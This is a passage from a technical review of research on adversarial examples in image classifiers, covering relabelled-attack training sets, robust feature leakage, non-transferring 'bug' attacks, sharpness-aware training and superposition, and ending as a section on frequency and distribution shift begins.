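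Even in 2019, training on the robust set fell well short of adversarial training, partly because the set's pictures differ from ordinary photographs. At the 0.25 budget, the model scored 77.33% on the rebuilt training pictures, 62.49% on test pictures rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on the ordinary test images.

The shortfall grows with larger budgets and stronger attacks. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues found that the model trained on the robust set kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained four networks on a robust set of their own. At 8/255, these scored between 7% and 53% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent, but at most 0.4% under AutoAttack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found a smaller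 shortfall at the original $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.9%, close to the 21.85% reported in 2019. They also pointed out that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), which can make a large difference.

The finding holds in a weaker form than many readers assumed. Changing only the training data can make a standard model harder to fool with very small changes to an image, but it is no substitute for adversarial training. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining vulnerability comes from the data or the models.

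The method for building the non-robust set doesn't limit how far the pixels may move, and a standard model presumably uses some robust features as well as fragile ones, so robust features may also carry the label. The pictures look wrong to people, which suggests that fragile features carry the label but doesn't prove it. The two relabelled sets address this problem by keeping every change within a small limit.

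### Attacked images with wrong labels

For these sets, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image $x$, chose a target class $t$, and ran a targeted attack on a standard network. This is projected gradient descent that lowers the loss for $t$ instead of raising it for the correct class:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',t).$$

On CIFAR-10, the attack used 100 steps and a budget of 0.5, which is too small for a person to notice. Each image's correct label was then replaced with $t$. In the random version, $t$ is any class with equal probability. In the fixed version, $t is the class after the correct one on the list, so every airplane is labeled "automobile" and every truck, the last class, is labeled "airplane". To a person, both sets look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

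*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning by comparing two possible cases. In the first, an attack exploits a flaw in the model, such as a large weight on some quantity that has nothing to do with real frogs. A new network trained on the attacked images would learn to rely on that quantity, so it would do no better than guessing on ordinary photographs. In the second, the attack adds a pattern that real frogs also have, so the new network could recognise frogs it has never seen.

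The results fit the second world. The table shows the percentage of ordinary test images that each network labelled correctly.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 replication | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| Random relabelling | 63.3 | 62.0 | 87.9 |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7 | 33.4 | 64.4 |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, so all four relabelled results there are far above chance. The replication's accuracy was close to the original for random relabelling but about ten points lower for fixed relabelling. The 2019 networks also scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected, so their accuracy was not specific to the heavily used original test set. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies random relabelling to medical images.

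The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the nine groups. If each class supplies the same number of test images, a program that always answers "dog" is right about 58% of the time. But a network trained on either relabelled set would not learn to favour that answer, because random relabelling makes all nine labels equally common, and fixed relabelling gives the label "dog" only to pictures from another, much smaller group.

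Fixed relabelling gives the more striking result of the two versions, although its accuracies are lower. In the random set, the visible content of a picture is useless for predicting its label, so a network has little to learn from except the perturbation. In the fixed set, the visible content predicts the label perfectly. A network could fit all the training data by learning to recognise each class in the ordinary way and giving it the new label, for example calling airplanes automobiles. It would then make the same substitutions on the test images, and its accuracy would be close to zero.

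Ilyas and colleagues measured how much the network had learned from the visible objects by scoring it again with each test label moved to the next class. Its predictions matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of the images and the true labels on 43.7%. The network had therefore learned more from the invisible perturbations than from the visible objects, even though both predicted the training labels.

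They also rebuilt the fixed set by attacking an adversarially trained network instead of a standard one. Such a network barely uses features that are both fragile and predictive, and its answers seldom change within the budget, so the perturbations should contain little of these features. This time the new network matched the true labels on only 5.8% of the test images and the shifted labels on 65.5%. The visible objects were as easy to learn from as before, so the difference must come from the perturbations.

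These test accuracies show that non-robust features occur in unaltered photographs and predict the label, but they do not measure how much a normal network depends on those features. An attack of 100 steps raises the target class's score as far as the budget permits, and the resulting pattern may be stronger and more regular than anything in an unaltered photograph. A network that relies on this pattern over the visible object might give much less weight to the natural version.

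*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) removed every photograph of a cat from a set of attacked images and trained a network on the rest. The network still recognised cats in clean test images, presumably because it had learned from other pictures that the attack had pushed towards "cat". It failed on clean frogs, the class the attack had pushed the missing cats towards, and tended to classify them as trucks, the target class for frog pictures. So it had learned from the visible frogs as well as from the perturbations.

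### Robust feature leakage

A small perturbation can also add a small amount of a robust feature to an image. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change its value by up to 0.1. The feature is robust because the attack cannot change its sign.

After random relabelling, half of the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs. The attack then pushes them all towards "cat", so the feature equals 1.1 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs, an average of 0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1. The difference is small, but a network that finds it learns that positive values mean "cat", a rule that classifies every clean image correctly. High test accuracy could therefore come from a robust feature.

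With fixed relabelling, the trace does not help the network classify clean images. Every dog has the label "cat" and a feature value of −0.9, and every cat has the label "dog" and a value of 0.9. A network that relies on this feature learns to label negative values "cat" and positive values "dog", so it gets every clean image wrong.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10. He trained a robust linear classifier, whose ten outputs, one per class, are weighted sums of the pixel values. The worst attack on a linear function can be calculated exactly, so he could prove that these outputs, which he used as features, were robust within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25. He then trained linear classifiers on the two relabelled sets with only these ten features as input. The classifier trained on the random set had 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, and the one trained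 on the fixed set had 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

Goh concluded that robust features can explain at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. However, 88% is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the corresponding CIFAR-10 accuracy is only 63.3%, so leakage of robust features matters more than his comparison suggests. After subtracting the 10% that guessing would achieve, leakage accounts for 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter. It could account for more, since a deep network might pick up robust cues that ten weighted sums miss. It could also account for less, since the attack that made the training sets had a budget of 0.5, twice the 0.25 in Goh's proof, and a feature that is robust at 0.25 may not be robust at 0.5.

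A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They made the random set by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose perturbations should contain few useful non-robust features. A new network trained on this set still reached 25.2% accuracy on the test images.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed with the concern and said it was one of the main reasons they built the fixed set. If the perturbations contained only leaked robust cues, a network trained on that set would mostly predict the shifted labels, but it predicted the true ones far more often. Goh also thought that the fixed result was more reliable and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of its accuracy. The fixed set's 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%, which reflects a mixture of two effects.

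Theoretical results give another reason not to rely too heavily on random relabelling. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* proves, for a simple network and mutually orthogonal training examples, that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* extends this kind of result to any data distribution if the network is wide enough. If learning from perturbations does not depend on the distribution, it may also work for data whose useful features are all robust, with the perturbations containing faint copies of those features. The fixed set distinguishes that case from the one Ilyas and colleagues proposed, in which the perturbations contain useful non-robust features.

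### Copying the model or learning about the data

All four training sets were made using a trained network, so a new network trained on them may only be copying the old one. Eric Wallace raised this possibility in the published discussion of the work. He had found that networks can also learn from unattacked images that an earlier model had mislabelled.

Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new network cannot be copying the first network's weights, because the experiments also work when it has a different architecture. They agreed that it may well be copying features, but said their theory predicts this. For example, a moderately accurate model might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a meadow a frog. A second network trained on such mistakes would learn the same association, and would label some real frogs correctly because frogs often sit on green backgrounds.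 Copying features improves accuracy on new photographs only if those features predict the label. This seems right, and it also shows that the experiments examine only non-robust features that some network has already learned.

Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features should be called useful. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. One learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. The lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for the robust CIFAR-10 set and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet,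 a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134.

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a model associates it with a label. This comparison goes too far, because a planted pattern is absent from ordinary photographs. The networks of Ilyas and colleagues, however, classified unmodified photographs.

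The low ratios also have a simpler explanation. Each picture in the non-robust set visibly shows its random starting image, so a method that never sees the label is likely to learn about that visible object rather than the faint pattern on top of it. The result shows that these patterns matter much less when labels do not guide the learning. But non-robust features still meet the definition of a useful feature, which requires only a correlation with the label.

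It is less clear that robust and non-robust features are separate kinds of pattern. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), a network's fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as its more robust ones. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations contain features people can recognise, and suggests that this partly explains why networks can learn from mislabelled attacked images. Neither claim contradicts the accuracies above, because a network's response to a faint ear or wing can be fragile even if the ear or wing itself is not. But if these claims are right, perturbations have more in common with ordinary image features than they appear to, and no rebuilt training set can fully separate robust features from non-robust ones.

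### Why attacks transfer between models

Ilyas and colleagues used five network designs to test their claim that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features. They trained each design on the fixed-relabelling set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, and recorded its accuracy on ordinary test images. High accuracy means that the design readily learns the features the ResNet-50 uses. They also trained a separate copy of each design on normal data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled that copy.

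The transferred attacks more often fooled the designs that learned more from the fixed set. The same relationship held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network chose the attacker's target class. This test is stricter because two networks could both make mistakes on an image for unrelated reasons.

The link is only a correlation across five designs. Designs that resemble a ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures for some reason unrelated to patterns in the data. Li and colleagues provide some evidence against a purely architectural explanation. In their tests, attacks transferred well between three quite different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. The training objective affected transfer more than the architecture did, as we would expect if transfer depends on the features that training selects.

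A more direct test is to train a network on adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. Preetum Nakkiran made examples that fool one network but not other, identically trained networks. A network trained on these examples did not learn to classify ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues added his set to their comparison of the five designs, and it fell on the same trend line, with little transfer and little learning. Crawford and colleagues repeated the test in 2026. Training on their non-transferable version of the random set gave 11.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 62.0% for the ordinary version. For the fixed set, the figures were 7.8% and 33.4%.

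This is good evidence for the proposed link between transfer and shared features, but it limits what the rebuilt sets can prove. They show that CIFAR-10 contains fragile patterns that predict the labels, that a network can learn to classify from them, and that the usual attacks use them, but not that every attack does. Nakkiran's examples fool the network they target, yet they contain almost nothing that another network can use on ordinary photographs.

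## Experiments on single attacks: features or bugs

Training on thousands of attacked images shows what the attacks have in common, but not how each one works. Some may exploit only a quirk of one trained model. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, to distinguish them from attacks that add or remove a predictive pattern in the data.

### Building attacks that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, suspected that ordinary projected gradient descent picks up predictive patterns along the way. An attack that turns a dog into an airplane follows the gradient towards "airplane", and part of that direction may simply make the picture bluer, because airplanes tend to appear against the sky. To avoid this, he trained ten more ResNet-18 networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. He then looked for changes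 that fooled the target network $f$ but not the other ten, by lowering

$$L(f,x,t)+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the correct one. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer. The second penalises anything that makes the other ten less sure of the right one. Making the dog picture bluer would lower the first term but raise the second, so the attack has little reason to do it.

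Nakkiran tested the attacks on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used to build them. He also repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment, in which a network trains on attacked images labelled as the next class. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Relearning: true labels | Relearning: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
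| Non-transferring, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Non-transferring, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

So nearly every image has an attack within the usual $\ell_\infty$ bound that fools one network and almost no others. The relearning result is slightly ambiguous, because the second term of the loss may strengthen fragile patterns of the correct class. That would help the new network learn the shifted labels and push its accuracy on the true labels below chance. Random relabelling avoids this problem, because neither the visible object nor a pattern of its class predicts the label. When Crawford and colleagues used non-transferring attacks with random labels, the new network was still barely better than guessing.

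Nakkiran also constructed a problem whose data contain no fragile direction. Each image is all white or all black, with pixel values of 1 or −1 plus random noise of up to 0.1, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. A rule that uses only the sign of the pixels withstands any change smaller than 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

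Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to say that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They had argued that fixing bugs would not be enough, because standard attacks also reverse features that help to classify ordinary images. They accepted the black and white squares as a neat demonstration, and pointed out that networks trained on them stay robust if there is no label noise or overfitting. The reply is consistent with their experiments, although the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests the stronger claim that adversarial examples are never bugs. The reply does not establish how often an ordinary attack is a bug.

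### Scoring one attack at a time

Crawford and colleagues tried to answer this with a score for each successful attack. To score an attack on a network $f_0$, they:

1. Train four copies of $f_0$ with the same design, data and procedure but different random starting weights.
2. Average the four copies' class probabilities for the clean image, and do the same for the attacked image.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages.
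4. Divide it by the average distance between the copies' outputs for two clean images, one from the original class and one from the target class.

The Jensen–Shannon distance compares two lists of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, with their midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the attack changed the copies' output as much as swapping the picture for a real one of the target class would. A score near 0 means that the attack hardly changed their output, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug. The division in step 4 is needed because confident networks produce larger distances between any two classes.

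Suppose there are two classes, and the copies are 95% sure that a clean image shows a truck and 90% sure after the attack. The distance between these predictions is 0.068. Two clean images that the copies label "truck" and "automobile" with 95% confidence are 0.70 apart, so the score is about 0.10. Attacks that score below 0.10 therefore lower the copies' confidence by only a few percentage points.

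The next table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, with the model's robust accuracy in brackets. The attacks were targeted, with 100 steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Sharpness-aware training optimizes the weights so that the loss stays low even if they change slightly.

| Budget | Standard | Sharpness-aware | Adversarial | Standard, on the robust set |
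|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 (66.5) | 27.8 (79.1) | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 (3.7) | 16.2 (7.5) | – | 40.3 (42.2) |
| 5/255 | 14.5 (0.7) | 3.8 (0.7) | 42.8 (78.8) | 30.9 (9.3) |
| 8/255 | 0.2 (0.7) | 0.2 (0.6) | 36.6 (61.6) | 9.6 (2.0) |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5 (14.2) | – |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 (1.4) | – |

On the standard model, most successful attacks at the smallest budget look like bugs, but almost none do at the usual 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than exploiting a data feature, and that gradient attacks tend to use data features once the budget allows it. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the share of successful attacks that look like bugs falls more gradually, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

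These figures cover only the attacks that gradient descent finds, not all that exist. Any change allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a larger budget cannot remove a bug. When Nakkiran searched specifically for non-transferring attacks at 8/255, he found one for nearly every image. Ordinary descent keeps raising the target score after the label flips, and with a large budget it can add a pattern that the copies also respond to, even if a bug would have been enough to flip the label.

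Some of the low scores at 1/255 may not be bugs either. Most attacks that succeed at this budget are on images that $f_0$ only just classified correctly. A slight change to a real data feature could change $f_0$'s prediction on such an image and barely affect copies that were more confident. The cut-off of 0.10 is also arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and feature attacks probably lie on a continuum. With a stricter cut-off of 0.01, the share of bugs at 1/255 is 23.1%.

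They also conclude that adversarial training protects against bugs as well as teaching more robust features. At 5/255, after allowing for the images each model gets wrong anyway, bugs affect roughly 4% of all test images for the adversarially trained model and 14% for the standard one. Bugs make up a larger share of successful attacks on the adversarially trained model (42.8%, against 14.5% for the standard one), but far fewer attacks on it succeed. At 8/255, bugs affect more images for the adversarially trained model, about 10% against 0.2%, because attacks on the standard model use data features instead. The evidence for protection is therefore good only at small budgets.

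### Sharpness-aware training

The effect of sharpness-aware training is in dispute. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, compared the two methods because their formulas are so similar. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss over small changes $\delta$ to the image. Sharpness-aware training leaves the image alone and minimises the worst loss over small changes $v$ to the weights:

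$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(w+v,x,y)\Big].$$

In a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, changing the input by $\delta$ gives $Wx+W\delta$, and changing the weights by $V$ gives $Wx+Vx$. In both cases, the later layers have to tolerate a small shift in $Wx$.

In one comparison, sharpness-aware training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255, or about 0.13. It also raised clean accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%. Two versions of adversarial training reached 52.4% and 57.5% under attack, but their clean accuracy was only 58.3% and 64.2%.

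Zhang and colleagues attributed the gain to robust features. They used the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and $n$ weak ones of mean $\eta y$, and computed the ratio of the weight on the strong feature to the total weight on the weak ones. Adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon$ multiplies this ratio by $\eta/(\eta-\varepsilon)$, and sharpness-aware training with a weight change of size $\rho$ multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac23\rho^2$. The theory predicts the right direction, but sharpness-aware training with $\rho=0.1$ raises the ratio by less than 1%, whereas adversarial training with $\varepsilon=\eta/2$ doubles it. A shift that small seems unlikely to explain a gain of 22 points.

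Crawford and colleagues instead propose that sharpness-aware training removes bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before. In their tests, this training cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.01 at 1/255 from 23.1% to 0.5%. To measure how large a change it takes to alter a data feature, they followed the gradients of the copies instead of those of $f_0$ and recorded the smallest change that fooled $f_0$. The average was 0.013 per pixel value for both the standard and the sharpness-aware model, and 0.051 for the adversarially trained one. Bugs also sit in unusually sharp dips of the loss, so it makes sense that a method designed to flatten the loss would remove them.

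This explanation fits better with the unchanged clean accuracy, since a model that stopped using fragile but predictive features should lose some accuracy. But the copies of the sharpness-aware model were also trained with the sharpness-aware method. If that method makes networks from different seeds more alike, attacks will transfer between them more often, and the scores will rise even if each network has as many weak points as before. The size of the smallest feature-changing attack is better evidence than the fall in the number of low scores, although it also depends on the copies.

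### What transfer between seeds can show

These scores all depend on the assumption that an attack uses a data feature if it also affects copies of the network trained from other seeds. The relearning results support this assumption, because a new network trained on attacks that don't transfer learns almost nothing about ordinary photographs.

As a second check, Crawford and colleagues took test images attacked at a budget of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Training with these alterations should favour patterns that survive them. Images from ordinary attacks kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images from attacks built not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct label. Both checks compare two extremes, so they do not establish what an intermediate score means.

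An attack could fail to transfer even though it uses a real pattern, because one network may learn small clues that another ignores, such as the texture of a dog's nose. If this were common, a new network trained on non-transferring attacks with random labels would have learned those clues and done much better than chance, but it did not.

The opposite error, counting a bug as a feature, is harder to rule out. The copies share a design and a training procedure, so they may also share flaws unrelated to the data. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transfer only weakly between standard classifiers of different designs, but strongly between adversarially trained ones. If Crawford and colleagues had used copies of other designs, they might have counted many more bugs in the standard model. However, Li and colleagues found good transfer between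 three designs trained with labels, so transfer between designs must depend on the attacks and networks involved.

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested classifiers that do not learn their features. They attacked VGG16, a neural network, and passed the resulting images to simpler classifiers that receive only a summary of edge directions, computed by a fixed formula. These classifiers were also vulnerable. A flaw shared by similar networks cannot explain this, but the attack may have damaged the edges, as noise would, without adding any pattern of the target class.

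### Features that help only one kind of training

Li and colleagues argued that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning rather than "real" features. As evidence, they reported that these features had low relative usefulness to self-supervised methods, which learn without labels (0.307 at worst on CIFAR-10, against 0.791 for robust features).

They had taken those non-robust features from a supervised network, so supervised training unsurprisingly benefited most from them. In a further experiment, they instead extracted non-robust features from each type of self-supervised network, starting from random noise, and trained all four kinds of network on the results. The table shows the accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

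| Features taken from a network that learned by | Supervised | Matching altered copies | Filling in patches | Removing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching altered copies | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Filling in patches | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Removing noise | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

Each method did best with its own features, though only by a small margin in the second row. The images started as noise, so no object from a starting photograph could have affected the networks' outputs. Supervised learning is therefore not a special case, and networks trained in different ways seem to learn different non-robust features.

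The differences between methods are also a matter of degree. Li and colleagues attacked a network trained by matching altered copies. When the attack used the network's own training loss, accuracy on the classification task fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. With a simpler loss that pushes the network's internal representation away from its original value, accuracy fell to 33.2%. Part of the apparent gap between methods therefore came from the design of the attack.

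These features are better described as specific to certain methods than as unreal. Li and colleagues' conclusion follows only if a truly useful feature has to work for every method. A list of non-robust features made with one kind of network may therefore not apply to another.

### Why the robust set gives so little robustness

Researchers also disagree about why standard training on the robust set gives far less robustness than adversarial training. Li and colleagues concluded that robust features are not enough, and that some of the vulnerability must come from the model. In their AutoAttack tests at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, supervised training on a robust set gave 3.5% robust accuracy, and the worst self-supervised method gave 0.23%.

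Crawford and colleagues concluded that the model trained on the robust set had gone back to using non-robust features, although its training pictures were supposed to contain none. They also tested whether bugs could explain the successful attacks on this model, since a training set of robust features might not prevent bugs. They rejected that explanation because, at 8/255, fewer than one in ten of these attacks scored below 0.10, and the rest changed the copies' answers too.

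To check, they built a second-order robust set by repeating the procedure that had produced the first set, this time using the internal representation of the model trained on that set. If that model relied on robust features, the new pictures should look like the images they were made to match. Instead they looked mostly like their random starting images, as pictures in the non-robust set do. The test is clever, but its result depends on looking at sample pictures, and the model's scores fall somewhere between those of a standard model and an adversarially trained one.

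Crawford and colleagues explain the return of fragile features by arguing that a large robust feature is made up of many smaller ones. A picture that contains the whole outline of a dog also contains every small detail that goes with dogs, and a network trained in the standard way can rely on those details. Including a robust feature in a dataset therefore does not guarantee that a network will use it. An experiment by Li and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained networks on the same robust dataset with and without random flips, crops and colour changes. Using all three raised robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 from 8.2% to 20.8%, while clean accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 82.5%.

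The two readings are closer than they seem. Li and colleagues argued that the data alone do not determine a network's vulnerability, and this follows if the features it learns depend on how it processes and trains on the images. Crawford and colleagues add evidence that the weakness still involves predictive patterns and is not mainly due to bugs.

### Robust and non-robust features entangled

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* directly tests the idea that non-robust features are small parts of larger features. It distinguishes non-robust features that respond to parts of a meaningful pattern, such as a cat's whiskers, from those that respond to unrelated accidents of the dataset. The researchers trained networks on the randomly relabelled and fixed-relabelled sets, so that the networks relied mainly on non-robust features. They then used adversarially trained networks to rebuild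 the test images so that only robust features should predict the labels. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the networks trained on the relabelled sets would do no better than chance on the rebuilt images.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random labels scored between 21% and 23% on the rebuilt test images. Leakage of robust features could account for some of that accuracy. Networks trained with fixed relabelling, which controls for leakage, scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, just above the 10% expected from guessing. On the nine ImageNet groups, networks trained this way scored between 22% and 24%, although chance is harder to define there because the groups differ in size.

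The CIFAR-10 effect is small and could have causes other than entanglement. An adversarially trained network can still give some weight to fragile features, which would then appear in the rebuilt test images. The experiment supports the existence of entangled features, but it does not show that most non-robust features are entangled.

Slightly robust features appear to be more common across networks than fragile ones. A standard network labelled 79.9% of the test images correctly when the images imitated the features of a slightly robust network (trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1/16), but only 58.3% when they imitated those of another standard network. Targeted attacks made on a slightly robust network also transferred to other network designs much better than attacks made on a standard one. Transfer therefore depends partly on how widely networks share a feature, and a low score on Crawford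 and colleagues' measure may sometimes mean only that a feature is unusual.

### More features than neurons

Another group of explanations starts inside the network. Superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length one in the space of the layer's activations, and when there are more features than dimensions, these directions cannot all be at right angles. If the features have strengths $a_i$, reading out feature $j$ gives

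$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 50 features each overlap with $v_j$ by 0.1, activating each by 0.05 adds 0.25 to the reading.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features per dimension, but it drew no firm conclusion about how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. Their networks had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. With rarity held fixed, adversarial training reduced superposition.

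Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they looked for indirect signs of it in ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained models more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took to mean that these models had less superposition. Attacks by projected gradient descent also raised the number of active features in the last stage of a network from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the theory, but a robust model's activations would also be easier to rebuild if the model kept less information about each image.

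Elimadi proposed that robustness reduces superposition in the toy networks because adversarial training drops non-robust features, so fewer features have to share the space. The main evidence is the experiment in which adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features out of 100, while standard training kept all 100 at two of the four rarity levels tested. This explanation fits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues.

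However, the design made that outcome very likely. Elimadi multiplied the strong features by 6 and the weak ones by 0.2, and set the attack budget at a tenth of the average size of an input. That budget was about 1, five times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attack could overwhelm any weak feature, so keeping it would not have helped the network.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and computed each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

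$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

which equals 10 if a layer uses ten features equally and less if it uses some of them rarely. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In networks with plenty of capacity for a simple task, adversarial training increased this number while making the network more robust. It reduced the number when the task was hard or the network small. Superposition therefore cannot be the only cause of vulnerability, and neither can robustness always consist in dropping features.

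In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) make the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. They found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts on a network with as many hidden dimensions as classes. They did find adversarial examples for networks with fewer dimensions, and the attacks closely matched the directions that the theory predicts from the interference between features.

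This task also shows that attacks can transfer between seeds without exploiting a fragile pattern in the data. When the inputs were independent, networks from different seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when the inputs were correlated in a way that forced every network into nearly the same arrangement. The network with enough dimensions shows that the evidence itself was not fragile. The attacks transferred because the networks had compressed the same data in the same way, but the measure of Crawford and colleagues would count them as attacks on data features.

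It is less certain how much of this applies to ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the class scores. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the classes it did not target, with a correlation of 0.89, but the network's clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, because the network then used only about six dimensions. Interference between class directions can therefore shape attacks on real images, but mainly in networks that compress their classes much more than CIFAR-10 requires.

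## Frequency tests: which corruptions hurt which models

Experiments on attacks cannot show why models also fail on fog or camera noise. Researchers who study distribution shift (any difference between the pictures a model trains on and those it is later given) attribute both failures to superficial correlations, which predict the label in the training data but stop predicting it when conditions change. Both deliberate attacks and bad weather break these correlations. On this view, adversarial examples are the worst case of distribution shift, and non-robust features are one kind of superficial correlation.

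Yin and colleagues illustrate the principle with handwritten digits altered so that the position of a single pixel gives away the label. A model trained on these images can label them without learning the shapes of the digits, and it does badly once the pixel is removed. Real photographs contain less obvious cues. They trained and tested ImageNet models on photographs put through a severe high-pass filter, which left only detail nearly invisible to people, and the models still reached about 50% accuracy. With a severe low-pass filter, which left little more than blobs of colour, accuracy was over 30%.

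Ilyas and colleagues welcomed the high-pass result and agreed that models should withstand far more than small attacks. But one can always explain a failure afterward by supposing that the corruption destroyed something the model relied on, so this explanation is testable only when it predicts in advance which corruptions will hurt which models.

### Errors in random noise

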